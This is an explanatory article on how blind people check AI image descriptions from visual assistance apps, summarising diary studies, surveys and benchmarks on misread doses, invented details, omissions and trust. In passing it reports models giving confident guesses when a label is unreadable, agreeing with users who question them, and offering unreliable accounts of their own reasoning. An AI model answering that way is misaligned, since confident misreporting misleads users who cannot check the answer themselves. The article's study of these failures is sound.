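# How blind people check AI image descriptions, and which errors the checks miss

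## Why is an AI image description hard to check without sight?

A visual assistance app tells its user what a phone's camera or a stored picture shows. Blind users (people who are blind or have low vision) use these apps to read letters and food packets, tell tins apart, match clothes or learn the layout of an unfamiliar room. Some apps connect the user to a sighted person by video, but most now use AI to describe the image, and some of the descriptions are wrong. A blind user who doubts a description can't simply look at the object, as a sighted person could, and has to check it some other way.

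Blind people have found many other ways to check a description. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States, 25 of them totally blind, who used visual assistance apps daily or weekly. Participants tested the apps on familiar things, used touch and other senses, chose when to ask a sighted person, and checked the same item with a second app. How well these checks work depends on the kind of mistake the app has made, which depends on how the app turns a picture into speech.

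### What the apps run on

Text recognition, also called OCR, turns printed text in a picture into text that a phone can read aloud. The software finds the parts of the image that look like writing, matches the shapes to letters and digits, and puts the lines in order. Object recognition software is trained on many labelled photographs and names an object with the label that fits best, often only a word or two. In Google's illustration of its Lookout app, a phone is pointed at two bar stools and the app returns "two stools".

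A multimodal model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It takes a picture and a typed or spoken question, then writes a free-form answer one word fragment at a time, so that each fits both the picture and the words already written. The user can then ask follow-up questions about the same picture.

Most of the well-known apps began with the older methods. Alharbi and colleagues list Seeing AI, TapTapSee and Envision among the apps that typically use text recognition, object recognition and similar techniques. Seeing AI, from Microsoft, has a separate "channel" for each task. According to the company's post *Seeing AI app launches on Android*, the Short Text channel speaks writing as soon as it appears in front of the camera, and the Documents channel gives audio guidance for capturing a whole page. A Products channel beeps to guide the user to a barcode. Describing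 a whole scene was harder, and Microsoft called that channel "experimental" when it announced the first release in *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*.

Be My Eyes began with live video calls, which its users still place to sighted volunteers. The company says it has more than 7 million volunteers. It later added Be My AI, which Alharbi and colleagues describe as built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Seeing AI and Envision have since added multimodal models. In April 2026, Envision announced scene description and question answering that run on the phone itself, using Google's Gemma 4 (Envision, 2026).

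Smart glasses move the camera from the hand to the face. Some, such as Ray-Ban Meta, use a multimodal model to answer spoken questions about what is in view. Be My Eyes also works with those glasses, though its help pages list Be My AI as unsupported on wearable devices.

Live-video assistants let the user talk while the camera runs, instead of relying on a single photo. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Live both offer this. On October 1, 2026, Google added Guided Vision, a setting for blind users, to Gemini Live. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reported that the setting runs on phones with Android 9 or newer and gives spoken instructions when the view is poor, such as "pan right", "tilt down" or "step back". Google developed it with Aira, a service that connects blind people to trained sighted agents, and with more than 1,000 of Aira's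 testers.

The models behind these products change quickly. Gemini Live had a new model by September 15 (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*) and a successor to it by December 2 (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation*). Test results for one version may not hold for the next, so a finding about errors needs to include the date and the name of the system.

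### What the makers say about relying on the answers

As of August 2026, the Be My Eyes help page *Using Be My AI* says it is not safe to rely on the tool for medicine bottles, dosages or "other safety issues". It also tells users to keep sensitive personal and financial papers away from the AI and to ask a trusted friend or relative instead.

*September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026), Google's preview of Guided Vision, suggests reading the fine print on a food label, among other uses. A footnote warns that the feature can make mistakes, is not a medical device or a mobility aid, and is not for navigation or obstacle detection. It is unclear whether this warning covers reading the small print on a medicine box. *Apps that make a difference*, a guide from the British sight-loss charity Sight Support West, advises treating Gemini Live as a support tool and not relying on it for important decisions.

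People use these tools for important decisions anyway. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind users keep a two-week diary while using an app that worked like Seeing AI and Be My AI. The researchers had built the app on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants asked it to identify medications, confirm dosages and check food for allergens. This is understandable, because a user may need to read a label now, and a friend may not be free until the evening.

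### One photo of a medicine bottle

Suppose a blind user photographs a pharmacy bottle. The label gives the patient's name, the drug, a strength of 100 mg, and the instruction to take one tablet twice a day. A small sticker warns against alcohol.

The photo itself can cause errors. A pill bottle is round, so a photo shows perhaps half of the label, and the user may not know which half. Letters near the edge of the curve look squeezed. A shaking hand or a dim kitchen can make the text harder to read, and a fingertip can cover the medicine's strength. Older tools read curved surfaces very badly. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Granquist and colleagues in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera, read every word of flat print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

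Next, the software has to read whatever text the photo captured. It may misread a 1 as a 7, or "mcg" as "mg", which changes the dose a thousandfold. Accuracy also depends on the label's language. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial text recognition is 99% accurate on printed English but less than 75% accurate on printed Arabic.

Software can recognize every character correctly and still put the text in the wrong order. Pharmacy labels often set blocks of text side by side, and software that reads straight across may run the end of an instruction into a phone number, or put the number of refills next to the word "tablets". The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed reported this kind of trouble with complex document layouts.

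Statements that nothing in the picture supports, usually called hallucinations, come mostly from multimodal models. If a fingertip hides the middle of "take one tablet twice daily", text recognition will tend to leave a gap or produce nonsense. A multimodal model may fill the gap based on how labels usually read, for example with "once daily". The listener hears the invented word in the same voice as the words the model actually read.

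A description can also leave out something important even when everything it says is true. The spoken answer about a medicine bottle may give the drug, strength and schedule but omit the sticker warning against alcohol. A user who doesn't know the sticker is there has no reason to ask about it.

### Why a fluent answer is harder to doubt

An older text-recognition app that misread a photo of a medicine bottle might have produced something like "TAKF 0NE TABIET TW1CE". Read aloud, this is obviously garbled, so the listener knows to try again. A multimodal model that misreads the same photo can answer that this is a white pharmacy bottle containing 200 mg tablets, one to be taken twice a day. The answer is grammatical and the drug comes in that strength, so the listener may not notice that one digit is wrong.

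Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found errors of this kind in their diary study, including a dosage of 200 mg where the label had 100 mg, a wrong address and a wrong cooking time. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people treat an answer's length, detail and human-like style as signs that they can trust it. Those qualities come largely from the model's command of language, so a model can write a detailed, confident sentence about a blurred label as easily as about a sharp one.

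A smaller share of errors sound wrong with multimodal models than with older tools, though older tools can also make errors that sound plausible. Text recognition can misread a single digit without garbling the text, and a short label such as "two stools" sounds plausible even when the objects are small tables. Multimodal models also describe scenes far better than the software they replaced, and users get less practice in doubting an app that is usually right.

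Listening makes checking even harder. A screen reader, such as VoiceOver on the iPhone or TalkBack on Android, reads text aloud one line at a time. A sighted reader who sees "200 mg" near the end of a long answer can glance back to check whether the beginning had the same figure, but a screen-reader user has to remember the first figure or step back through the text by line, word or character to find it. Speech also hides spelling, so a drug name with one wrong letter may sound almost the same as the right one.

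*AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific detail they need. Be My Eyes' help page explains that the app waits until the whole answer is ready before showing it, because words that appear one at a time work poorly with screen readers.

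### A bad photo or a bad answer?

When the app gives a strange answer about the bottle, the user often can't tell from the answer alone whether the label was facing away or the model misread a good photo. If the label was facing away, the user needs to turn the bottle and take another photo, but if the model misread it, another photo of the same side may produce the same mistake.

According to its help page, Be My AI asks for another picture when the first is out of focus or off-centre. Users can also ask "is this picture out of focus?", but the answer comes from the same AI, working from the same photo. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) reproduces the standing instructions that researchers extracted from Be My AI, one of which requires the model to suggest calling a volunteer whenever it is "not sure" of an answer. This safeguard fails when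 the model misreads a photo without registering any uncertainty.

Refusals are just as ambiguous. In the diary study, the app declined to read out names and addresses on letters for some participants but read the same sort of detail aloud for others. A user who hears that the app cannot provide a name may reasonably conclude that the photo was blurred and take more. The problem also occurs with live video. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), a blind participant asked for the details on a bottle's label, and ChatGPT, unable to get them, replied, "Are you able to read them off the label?" The participant could not tell from the reply whether the bottle was too far away, the wrong way round, or impossible for the system to read.

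### Evidence from outside, or another AI answer

Some of the checks that blind users have developed use evidence from outside the AI. For example, a user might shake a medicine bottle and hear liquid when the app described tablets, find a braille label that a relative stuck on it, remember that the doctor prescribed 100 mg, or phone the pharmacist. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's reading of a photo, so it can reveal a mistake even when every available AI system would make the same one.

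Other checks only compare one AI answer with another. The user opens a second app or rewords the question. A disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two apps may send the photo to the same company's model, and two different models may both misread the same squeezed digit. Asking a single model "are you sure it's 200?" is an even weaker check because, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note, these systems tend to agree with their users.

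A second photo is a partly independent check. It adds information about the bottle, especially if the user has turned it or moved to better light, but the same software reads it. A volunteer on a video call sees through the same badly aimed camera, but can ask the user to rotate the bottle and can say that the medicine's strength is out of view. Trying an app on a tin whose contents the user already knows also brings in an outside fact, but it tests the app in general, not its answer about the medicine bottle.

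Outside evidence would settle most doubts, but it isn't always available. *Finding the Signal in the Noise (2026)* found that blind people using AI tools and online forums to solve computer problems carried a disproportionate burden in verifying what the AI told them, and had to piece together scattered information to do it. For example, a user can tell a bottle of tablets from a bottle of syrup by touch, but not 100 mg from 200 mg if the pharmacy uses the same container for both. To tell those apart, the user needs a memory of the prescription, a label made in advance, or another person.

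## How often are the answers wrong, and which errors are hard to notice?

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues provides the fullest count of errors in everyday use. The researchers kept every photo and answer, and graded the answers themselves. Surveys and interviews capture only the mistakes that users noticed, so they are better evidence of which errors get noticed than of how many occur.

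### What the diary study measured

The study ran from October to December 2024. Thirteen of the 20 participants identified as blind and seven as having low vision, and all of them had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. The study's app, VisionPal, ran the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants took a photo, got a one-sentence description and could ask follow-up questions. Afterwards they rated the answers for satisfaction and trust. The researchers told them to use the app as much as they liked, but not to base critical decisions on its answers alone.

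Participants made 551 entries, about two-thirds of them in homes. The researchers compared each first description with its photo and counted the hallucinations. They found that 505 descriptions (91.8%) had none, 41 had one, and four had two or more. In one of those four, the app described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.

This measure is lenient in that a description got full marks if it contained nothing false, even if it left out what the user wanted to know. Participants asked follow-up questions in 375 entries (68%), and the app did much worse at answering these.

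Participants asked 626 follow-up questions. The researchers judged that 549 of these could be answered from the photo, and the app answered 311 of those (56.6%) correctly and in full. The table also counts answers that were true but incomplete, and abstentions, where the app refused to answer or said it couldn't.

| Result | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
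|---|---|---|
| Correct, or true but incomplete | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Partly or wholly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Abstention | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Technical failure or unrelated reply | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

These percentages include questions that got no answer, so they understate how likely an answer is to be wrong when the app gives one. Of the 468 answers the app gave, 122 (26%) contained something false. For questions about text or graphics, it was 54 of 118 answers (46%). Many of these errors involved numbers, such as oven temperatures, cooking times, portions and medicine doses.

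The app's refusals to answer gave users little protection against misread text. It mostly refused to read text because the model treated the content as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, the app still tended to give a confident-sounding answer. The researchers excluded questions that the photo could not answer from their accuracy figures, so the 22.2% probably leaves out some of these guesses.

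Answers were correct for 77.1% of questions about visible features, such as the colour of a shirt, and 57.9% of questions about what an object was. One sentence about the most obvious thing in a photo offers few chances for error, which may partly explain why first descriptions were more accurate than follow-up answers. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suspect that the way companies train these models contributes to the gap. People who rate answers during training may prefer a helpful-sounding guess to an admission of doubt, which would teach the model to guess. The diary study did not test that explanation.

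The participants were all experienced users, and beginners might take worse photos or ask questions that are harder to answer. Participants also contributed unevenly, from five entries to 62 each. The 22.2% error rate is a reasonable estimate for this group, this app and this version of GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence of how often any other app would be wrong.

### High trust, and what lowered it

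Participants rated the app's trustworthiness in 446 entries. The average rating was 3.76 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". Only 26 ratings (6%) were 1 or 2.

Participants may have noticed more of the errors than a comparison of that 6% with the 22.2% suggests, because each rating covered a whole entry, including a first description that was usually right, and a person can sensibly trust an app that has made one mistake. The low ratings typically came from participants who had found the mistake by acting on the answer or asking someone, and an error that nobody found couldn't lower a score. One participant learned that a car stereo button was not where the app had said it was. Another got a wrong airplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding, and gave the lowest satisfaction score.

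Users trusted older software less. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar diary study, in which 16 blind users tried an app that ran a Microsoft captioning model. Only 32% of the app's 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said about the scene. Users' trust averaged 2.43 out of 4, compared with 3.07 for VisionPal when converted to the same scale.

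Trust rose as descriptions improved, as one would hope, but users may carry that trust over to the follow-up answers, where errors were much more common. One VisionPal user gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers.

### Errors that give themselves away, and errors that don't

Some errors are absurd enough to reject at once. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind users in the United States about identifying packaged products with AI. Respondents reported that AI had identified green beans as spark plugs and a pair of boots as food. Anyone holding the boots would know that answer was wrong. Misread text can be just as obvious. People interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues had heard "dot corn" for "dot com" and "Heetos" for "Cheetos", and one of them now corrected such errors without thinking.

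Errors are harder to notice when the answer gets the type of product right but the particular product wrong. Garg and colleagues' respondents reported garlic powder identified as turmeric, frozen shrimp as frozen chicken, and agave nectar as maple syrup. An app also identified canned pears as canned peaches for a respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches. That mistake would only have kept him from eating the pears, but identifying peaches as pears could have put him in danger, and the two cans may feel identical.

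People sometimes discover errors like these later, by accident. One respondent used the wrong variety of lotion and didn't know it had left a white cast on the skin until someone mentioned it. Another noticed that a prescription seemed to be lasting too long and phoned the pharmacy.

A wrong number can be even harder to notice, like the 200 mg dose the app read from a 100 mg label. A user may eventually discover a wrong cooking time because dinner is undercooked, but a wrong dose may never have an effect that the user can connect to the app.

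An app can also mislead when it recognizes every character correctly. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees used Seeing AI to read a work document with a deadline written as "10/01". The app read this out as October 1, but the document meant January 10. If the app had read out the numbers as written, the listener could have noticed that the date was ambiguous, but "October 1" gave no sign of this.

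Listeners can usually tell when a table has been jumbled, but they can't easily correct it. One interviewee photographed a class schedule, and Seeing AI's reading left them unsure which professor taught which class. Another wanted the recipe on a box of brownie mix and heard a few lines of it mixed in with the nutrition information. Both were using Seeing AI's document feature in 2023 or earlier. If a multimodal model matched a class with the wrong professor in a fluent sentence, the listener wouldn't have jumbled speech to warn them.

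Some omissions are much easier to notice than others. Garg and colleagues asked how often various errors occurred, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very frequently"). Accurate descriptions that lacked critical information had the highest average, 3.82, while completely made-up descriptions averaged 2.66. The examples of missing information were mostly details the user was already looking for, such as the colour of a lipstick or the kind of beans in a tin, so the user could tell that the answer was incomplete.

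Omissions are hard to notice when the user doesn't know what a paper form contains. An interviewee told Alharbi and colleagues that Seeing AI would read the words beside a checkbox without mentioning the checkbox, and would read a question without mentioning the blank for the answer. Someone who relied on that reading could hand in an incomplete form even though everything they heard was accurate. Surveys of users probably undercount such omissions because people can't report what they didn't notice.

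An answer's tone is little help in judging whether it is correct. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports on a 2025 study in which researchers from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University tested 13 openly available models. They based the tasks on a questionnaire answered by people with visual impairments, and deliberately included pictures that did not contain enough information for a reliable answer. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". If this is also true of the models in commercial apps, listeners who trust a confident tone will be most misled on the hardest questions.

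### The mistakes that users report

The American Foundation for the Blind, a nonprofit, ran the largest of these surveys. In 2025 it asked 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them with disabilities, about their experiences with AI. Participants could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. *The AI Quagmire* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2026) reported the first results in March. In August, *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) looked more closely at the 622 participants who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud.

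Of those 622 people, 290 were blind or had low vision. About half of this group used AI descriptions at least once a day, and 93% used them to read text, the task on which VisionPal did worst. Sixty-one of the 290 (21%) reported that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. The diary study's 22.2% is close to this 21% only by coincidence, because it is the share of questions that got a false answer, not the share of people who could recall a harmful mistake.

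Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two reasons for the gap between blind and sighted users. Blind users can't look at the picture to confirm the answer, and some of them use AI for more serious tasks, such as reading medical and financial documents. Sighted users may also have come across fewer bad descriptions, since only 9% of them used AI descriptions daily.

One participant used AI to read the instructions on a tube of skin medicine, and the AI's answer was to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant called this an obvious error, and now confirms such things with a person. Another used AI to help read and fill in tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. Some of the information was wrong and would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the participant checked with a person first.

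The researchers heard about these errors because both people caught them. The medicine instructions were absurd for a tube of cream. If the AI had answered "apply four times a day" when the tube said two, the participant might have done that and had no incident to report. The tax errors were apparently not obvious, since it took a second reader to find them.

The survey also gives an indirect clue about unnoticed errors. Users with disabilities were more likely than other users to rate AI picture descriptions as mostly accurate (59% against 52%), but less likely to rate AI captions for speech that way (50% against 59%). In *Harms of AI in Various Contexts*, a chapter of the March report, the Foundation's researchers infer from this that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in picture descriptions.

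That may be right, but the comparison is loose. The disabled group included many sighted people with other disabilities, and most of the disabled caption users could hear. Blind users also use the apps for different tasks than sighted users do, and when they rate a description "mostly accurate", they may be comparing it with having no description at all.

### What blur and framing do to an answer

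Two-thirds of the respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description. Only six of the 86 felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough. To measure how much the photo matters, the researchers tested four models on 1,859 pictures of household products. Blind people had taken the pictures for VizWiz, an earlier service that sent their photos and questions to sighted helpers.

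The test included only photos that most of the sighted people who checked them could describe. For each photo, the researchers recorded the product, brand and variety, such as kidney beans, Great Value and light red. They marked all 7,436 descriptions by hand, counting one as correct only if it got all three details right. "Bad framing" means that part of the product lies outside the picture.

| Problem with the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
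|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
| All photos with problems | 1,130 | 75% | 72% | 44% | 36% |

GPT-4.1 made very few mistakes on good photos but failed on a quarter of the poor ones in which sighted people could recognize the product. Nearly 60% of the poor photos had more than one problem, so the lower rows describe common cases. Blur reduced accuracy most for GPT-4.1 and Llama, bad framing for Gemini, and rotation for Molmo.

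Some of these failures were incomplete answers. A description that identified the candy but left out "chewy" counted as wrong, whereas the diary study would have counted it as true but incomplete, so the two error rates aren't comparable. Many of the other failures were believable but made up. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred can of kidney beans, but Gemini called it sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama called it tomato soup and Molmo called it turkey chili. When the image showed a badly framed 12-pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper and the other three all answered Pepsi, so comparing those three answers would not have revealed the error.

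A small change in the photo could affect whether the models were right. All four failed to identify a sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred photo that cut off half of the "M". Three of the four got it right in a second photo that was still blurred and sideways but showed the whole "M".

GPT-4.1 identified products in round cans and bottles about as well as other products. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that older tools read curved surfaces very badly, because naming a product requires reading only a few large words, not all the small print on a pill bottle. Garg and colleagues could not reliably record expiry dates or ingredient lists from the photos, so their test leaves out some of the text that matters most for safety.

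### Newer models

These error rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and general tests show large improvements since then. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (July 2026), a test of visual tasks that are difficult for AI models, GPT-5.5 scored well above GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well above Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the product study. An app that runs a current model probably makes fewer mistakes than VisionPal did, but it's hard to judge how many fewer from such tests, because they don't use blind people's own photos and questions.

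VizWiz provides such photos and questions, and many developers test their models on it, but its scores can understate a model's accuracy. The official answer to each question is the one that most of ten sighted people gave, and it can be vaguer than a good model's answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a photo of a city for which the official answer was "tall buildings". GPT-4o correctly identified downtown Toronto, but the scoring counted that as an error. This is a good reason to prefer studies in which researchers checked each answer by hand.

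*RxScribe Bench* (2026) is the closest recent evidence on medicines. In this September test, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 each read 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics three times. Some of the handwriting was difficult, so the test is harder than reading a printed pharmacy label. All four models scored 20 to 29 percentage points lower on the table of medicines than on the rest of the sheet. All four also invented content, some of it in the most dangerous category. Those dangerous inventions came mostly from gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs rather than misread handwriting, so a sharper photo would not have prevented most of them.

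The four models differed in how readily they guessed. Muse Spark 1.2 invented the least, but it also attempted the least. Claude Opus 5 was the most likely to fill in fields the doctor had left blank. A blind user may find this error as hard to notice as the opposite one, where the AI doesn't mention a blank on a paper form, because an invented entry sounds the same as one the doctor wrote.

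## How do users learn which errors to expect?

Most users learn by trying the apps on things they already know. Alharbi and colleagues asked their interviewees what advice they would give a blind person new to these apps. Most recommended playing with the apps to find out what each does well and badly. One added that beginners should not practise on anything where a wrong answer could harm them.

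The researchers recruited through the National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organization. More than 300 people filled in a survey, and the researchers interviewed 26 people by video call in September and October 2023. Before the call, each participant sent three examples of using an app, chosen to show high, low and uncertain confidence in the answer. The 45- to 60-minute interviews started from these examples. They show what experienced users do and why, but the researchers did not measure how often each check gave the right result. All 26 used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI, so most of the errors they described came from the older kinds of software.

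### Testing an app on a familiar place

One participant tried Be My AI in a bar they visited often. It named brands that the participant "knew for a fact" the bar didn't sell. The participant suspected that the AI had recognized one tequila, assumed the bottle beside it was also tequila, and made up a brand because it couldn't tell which one it was.

The participant caught the error because they already knew what the bar sold. A first-time visitor would have heard a believable list of drinks and might have tried to order one. The participant also formed a theory about when the app invents things, which could help them with any shelf of bottles.

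Some users learn with help. Another participant compared the apps' answers with what a sighted partner saw, and concluded that text recognition does badly on colourful packaging. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users of AI chatbots and Be My AI between January and March 2024. The users had tested the tools with simple questions and then harder ones, and had also picked up tips from other blind users, training sessions and news articles.

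### Common errors and their causes

Text recognition turns "dot com" into "dot corn" because a printed "rn" looks much like an "m". It also dropped the first letter of "Cheetos", producing "Heetos". Unfamiliar scripts caused worse problems. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side, but Seeing AI could not handle the Arabic and missed the English too.

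Wrong numbers are harder to correct because they usually sound as believable as the right ones. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a study of 15 blind users who compared answers from several models. Two of the more experienced participants distrusted the numbers in a map description because they had learned that models often get numbers wrong.

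Look-alike products, such as garlic powder and turmeric, may differ only by a few words on the label. If the software can't read those words, it has to rely on the package's shape and colours. Garg and colleagues cite research suggesting that models mostly fail on things that were rare in their training data. This may be why Seeing AI described the Cambodian dancer on one participant's T-shirt as an animal. The participant knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it.

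Colours depend on the light as well as the object, so a yellowish bulb or a shadow can make the software misidentify them. Seeing AI labelled one participant's shirt light blue when the fabric felt like that of the lavender one.

Models also invent objects, partly because they learn which things usually appear together. If most training pictures of skis also show a person, a model may treat a person as evidence of skis. It can then report skis that aren't there, or miss real skis when nobody is near them. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that fails to recognize skis under a bear's paw.

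To measure the effect, they used AI to replace an object in each of 757 photos with something that rarely appears in such a setting, producing 1,387 altered pictures. They asked models whether various objects were present, including absent objects that often accompany the one they had replaced. Kimi-VL-A3B, a small open model, answered 75.2% of those questions correctly for the original photos and 85.4% for the altered ones. The original object apparently led it to report about ten more absent objects per hundred questions. For another small model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

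Four small open models also missed between 6.8% and 14.9% of the out-of-place objects. The editing may have made some objects harder to recognize, although the researchers removed poor-quality pictures by hand. They suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to this problem, so users can't assume that an update will fix it. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) still listed links between objects and their usual backgrounds as an important cause of model failures.

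Be My AI seems to have made the same kind of mistake with a photo that Adnin and Das used in their interviews. It described a man with a white cane and a guide dog, although the dog had no harness or other sign that it was a guide dog. When a participant demanded proof, Be My AI answered that it had assumed the dog was a guide dog because of the cane. That explanation fits the research, although a model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate.

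### Does the object fit the scene?

Users often reject an answer because it doesn't fit the setting. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study laughed when an app identified their cat as a rattlesnake. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people recognized that an "accordion" in a kitchen must be a mistake.

This check is much weaker when a model invents an object because it is common in that kind of scene, since the object will fit. Another tequila, for example, would fit in a bar. On a nature trail, Be My AI called a participant's white cane a "hiking pole", and did so again when the participant asked whether it might be a cane. The participant knew they were holding a cane, but a stranger who heard the description would have had no reason to doubt it.

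The check can also cause false alarms. Be My AI told a participant who worked in a school that there was a vending machine in the staff room. This seemed wrong, because the participant had worked in several schools and had never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

### How to test for one kind of error

Suppose a user wants to know whether an app invents cooking times that it can't read. They could test it like this:

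1. Choose a few packets and ask a sighted friend what the cooking times are and where they appear. Unusual times make a better test, because a model that guesses "ten minutes" for pasta will often be right.
2. Photograph the instructions and ask, "What is the cooking time?" Asking "Is it seven minutes?" would weaken the test, since models tend to agree with their users.
3. Cover the time with a thumb, take another photo, and ask the same question in a new chat. The app should now answer that it can't see the time. If it gives a number, it is guessing, even if the number is correct.
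4. Repeat this with the other packets, and note the date and the app so that the results can be compared after an update.

*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, by Hwang, Heo and colleagues, uses a similar comparison on a larger scale. It tests models on 2,671 pairs of images, each made up of an original and a damaged version, to study when models give information as if they had seen it although the evidence is missing or damaged.

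A home test is far too small to show that an app is safe. An app that misreads one number in 20 would still have about a 60% chance of reading ten in a row correctly. The test is better at revealing whether an app makes up details, because a single invented cooking time shows that it sometimes does.

The user also needs to know the right answer. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the researchers, who is blind, tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel. He switched the buttons on and off several times and reworded his questions to see whether the descriptions kept up with the changes and stayed consistent. His partner later told him that some details had been wrong. For example, Be My AI had described the power button as green when it wasn't lit. He knew which buttons he had pressed, but not how the panel looked afterwards. He called the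 discovery a "turning point" and concluded that he could not fully trust the results.

### When the lessons stop working

Learning which errors an app tends to make works best for errors that recur and sound odd. It also helps users decide what to use the app for. One of the 20 blind people Tang and colleagues interviewed between April and September 2024 used AI to choose photos to post online. In his experience, it rarely confused scenery with people, and he didn't mind if it got the type of tree wrong. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study avoided using AI to look for stains on clothes or find dropped items, because mistakes were likely and hard to check.

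Testing an app on familiar things may make it seem more reliable than it is elsewhere. At home, users can photograph common brands in good light and from an angle they have practised. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind users and reported that checking was easiest when people already knew the subject. One participant used their own expertise to catch a wrong measurement that the AI hadn't warned them about. But people often turn to AI because they lack that knowledge.

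Updates can make these lessons out of date. A participant told Chen and colleagues that Be My AI used to do very badly with numbers but now seemed "much better". A user who still rejects every number may now be rejecting many correct ones. But dropping the rule altogether would be risky, since many of VisionPal's errors in late 2024 involved numbers, and "much better" may still not be good enough for a medicine dose. One of Tang and colleagues' participants had experimented a lot with Be My AI but doubted that what she had learned would stay true, because the models seemed to change almost daily.

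Fluent answers also remove some of the clues users have learned to listen for, such as the nonsense word "Heetos". A multimodal model that reads the same damaged label will probably answer "Cheetos", and may do so even if the packet is a less familiar brand with a similar name.

Some users take confident wording as a sign of accuracy. One of Chen and colleagues' participants judged a chart description very reliable because it "sounded more factual" and didn't use words like "perhaps". That description was among those with the most factual errors in the study.

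### What users think the AI is doing

People's expectations about errors also depend on how they think the AI works. Most of the people Adnin and Das interviewed thought chatbots looked up answers on the internet, including some who used ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web. Others imagined a huge database, and one of them called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge". Only four described a machine that generates likely words, although 11 of the 19 had programming experience.

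These beliefs were mainly about written answers, but they could also affect how people judge image descriptions. Someone who thinks the AI looks things up will expect mistakes to come from outdated or unreliable sources, and may feel safest asking for plain facts. Someone who thinks it generates likely words has more reason to expect it to make up something believable when a label is unreadable. Adnin and Das did not test whether people with the more accurate picture caught more errors.

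When an image description was wrong, all the participants first suspected the photo. This is often sensible, because blur and bad framing matter a lot, but the model can also be at fault. In the photo of the man with the dog, Be My AI consistently mixed up which hand held the cane and which held the leash. One participant wondered whether uploading had flipped the picture, but it hadn't. A user who blames the photo may keep retaking it and never learn that the model can confuse left and right.

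Some users also believe they can teach the AI by correcting it. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study told Be My AI that it had given the wrong phone extension, and received an apology. The participant liked giving such feedback because it felt like a way to improve the system. But an apology in one chat doesn't mean the model will read the next extension correctly.

Later studies found both caution and high trust. Tang and colleagues' participants generally treated AI answers as provisional. Some used them even when they expected mistakes, for example to find keywords for a web search. A participant in Dey and colleagues' study checked information before using it at work because "there could be a hallucination". But *Signals of Provenance* (2025), which compared blind and sighted people's views of AI-generated content, found that blind participants often saw AI image descriptions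 as a net benefit and played down some of the risks. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said that some blind people have a "God" image of AI, especially those who don't know it well.

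## How do users check against touch, known facts and other people?

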